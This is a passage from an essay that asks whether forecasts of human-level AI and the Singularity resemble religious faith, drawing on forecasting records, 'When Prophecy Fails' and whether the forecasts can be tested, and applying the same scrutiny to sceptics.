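The essay is right to ask about forecasting records, but those records should determine how much we trust a forecast, whether or not it sounds religious. The essay's verdict on AI is also too sweeping. Its examples of failure date from the early 1990s or before, whereas forecasters in recent years have more often underestimated how AI would perform on tests. People who forecast from computing power also do use data, including figures on chips, spending and training runs. The essay's criticism is stronger when applied to predictions that machines will take over the world or end death, because nobody has a record of forecasting anything like that.

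A record of failed predictions is weaker evidence against predictions of human extinction than the essay suggests, as it partly acknowledges, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. But people could see human-level AI arrive and check the date, so the failed predictions of Simon and Minsky are useful evidence about such forecasts.

The argument from computing power also doesn't depend on a promise of salvation. Its premises are about brains, chips, methods and what might stop the work, and someone who expected human-level AI to make life worse could accept all of them. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, written in about 2014, called belief in the Singularity a faith, partly because its proponents thought processing power alone could produce intelligence. That complaint was reasonable at the time, but results from training large networks have since weakened it considerably.

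Some people who expect AI soon are afraid of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a sequel to Amodei's essay in which he warns that governments, technology companies and the public are vastly underestimating what could go wrong. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* argues that the core arguments for AI are solid, apart from the "hype and kookery" around it, and that AI could end badly for people. It is hard to attribute these predictions to wishful thinking when the people making them dread the outcome. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, and the results didn't support that idea.

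Fear of AI doesn't fully rebut the comparison with religion. Revelation is a frightening book, and most of its readers have hoped to be among the saved. Gebru and Torres call the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and many people who fear AI do expect something close to paradise if engineers can make it safe. A person can also enjoy knowing about a catastrophe that others refuse to see. Geraci's point about structure applies to people who fear AI almost as well as to those who are hopeful about it, even though the accusation of wishful thinking doesn't.

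### How faith would show in practice

A better way to detect faith is to watch what people do when the evidence goes against them. The most famous study of this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group led by Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. A flying saucer was supposed to rescue the faithful. According to the book, when neither the saucer nor the flood arrived, Martin announced that the group's faith had averted the disaster, and members who had avoided reporters began calling them. Festinger argued that people who have given up jobs and friends for a belief find it painful to admit a mistake, and that winning converts eases the pain.

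Thomas Kelly's 2025 paper *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* used newly opened archives to dispute most of this story. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin took back the prophecy and the group soon broke up. He also found that the researchers had interfered. Riecken, for example, had acted as a spiritual authority within the group. If Kelly is right, this case doesn't support the idea that failed predictions strengthen belief. Critics who say that AI forecasters become more fervent when their dates pass therefore need evidence for each case.

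One mark of faith is that no possible event would count against the belief. Vinge's forecast can be tested, because he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came after 2030. Kurzweil could lose his bet on the Turing test, but nothing comparable could settle his forecast of a singularity. Amodei's statement that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" has a milder form of the same fault, since "could" is compatible with any date.

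Forecasts also resemble religious prophecy when the date keeps moving but the argument stays the same. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times, but each time it published its reasons. Its latest revision is harder to defend because the project kept a model that had just performed badly. However, it admitted that it didn't know why the model had failed, and true believers seldom make that kind of admission.

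Believers can also treat disagreement as a moral failing. In his 2023 manifesto on technology, Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths, and called deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Doubting that faster AI development will save lives is at worst a factual mistake, but Andreessen makes it shameful to express that doubt by calling the deaths murder. Believers occasionally take part in rituals too. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked people to send messages about the Singularity at 20:45 on the first day of every month, in the belief that greater awareness would make it come sooner.

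People who dismiss human-level AI show the same marks. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) declared that there was no evidence at all for the Singularity, and that belief in "even mildly human-like AI, requires considerable delusion." Mildly human-like AI, on any ordinary reading of the phrase, existed within about five years. Calling the belief delusional left no room for an honest person to hold it and be right. The Popular Science article similarly says that anyone who claims to understand biological intelligence is "a fool, or a liar", although it also allows that breakthroughs could happen. And someone who uses Gebru and Torres's history of eugenics to dismiss a calculation about chips is treating dissent as sin.

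Horgan debated Kurzweil at a conference in 2008 and treated the Singularity as a joke. He now admits that ChatGPT surprised him, but he still calls the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy and says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since the debate. Amodei points out that CAR-T, a treatment that reprograms a patient's own immune cells, has largely cured some kinds of leukaemia. Horgan doesn't say what he would count as a breakthrough, and he may not count this.

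Ramez Naam is still sceptical, but he now has a better argument. In the Popular Science article he said that engineers were building better and better specialized systems but weren't moving towards general AI at all. That became hard to maintain once a single language model could write programs, translate and solve research problems in mathematics. He now argues from the length of the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and Google. Those figures will change as the systems improve, so this argument could turn out to be wrong within a year or two.
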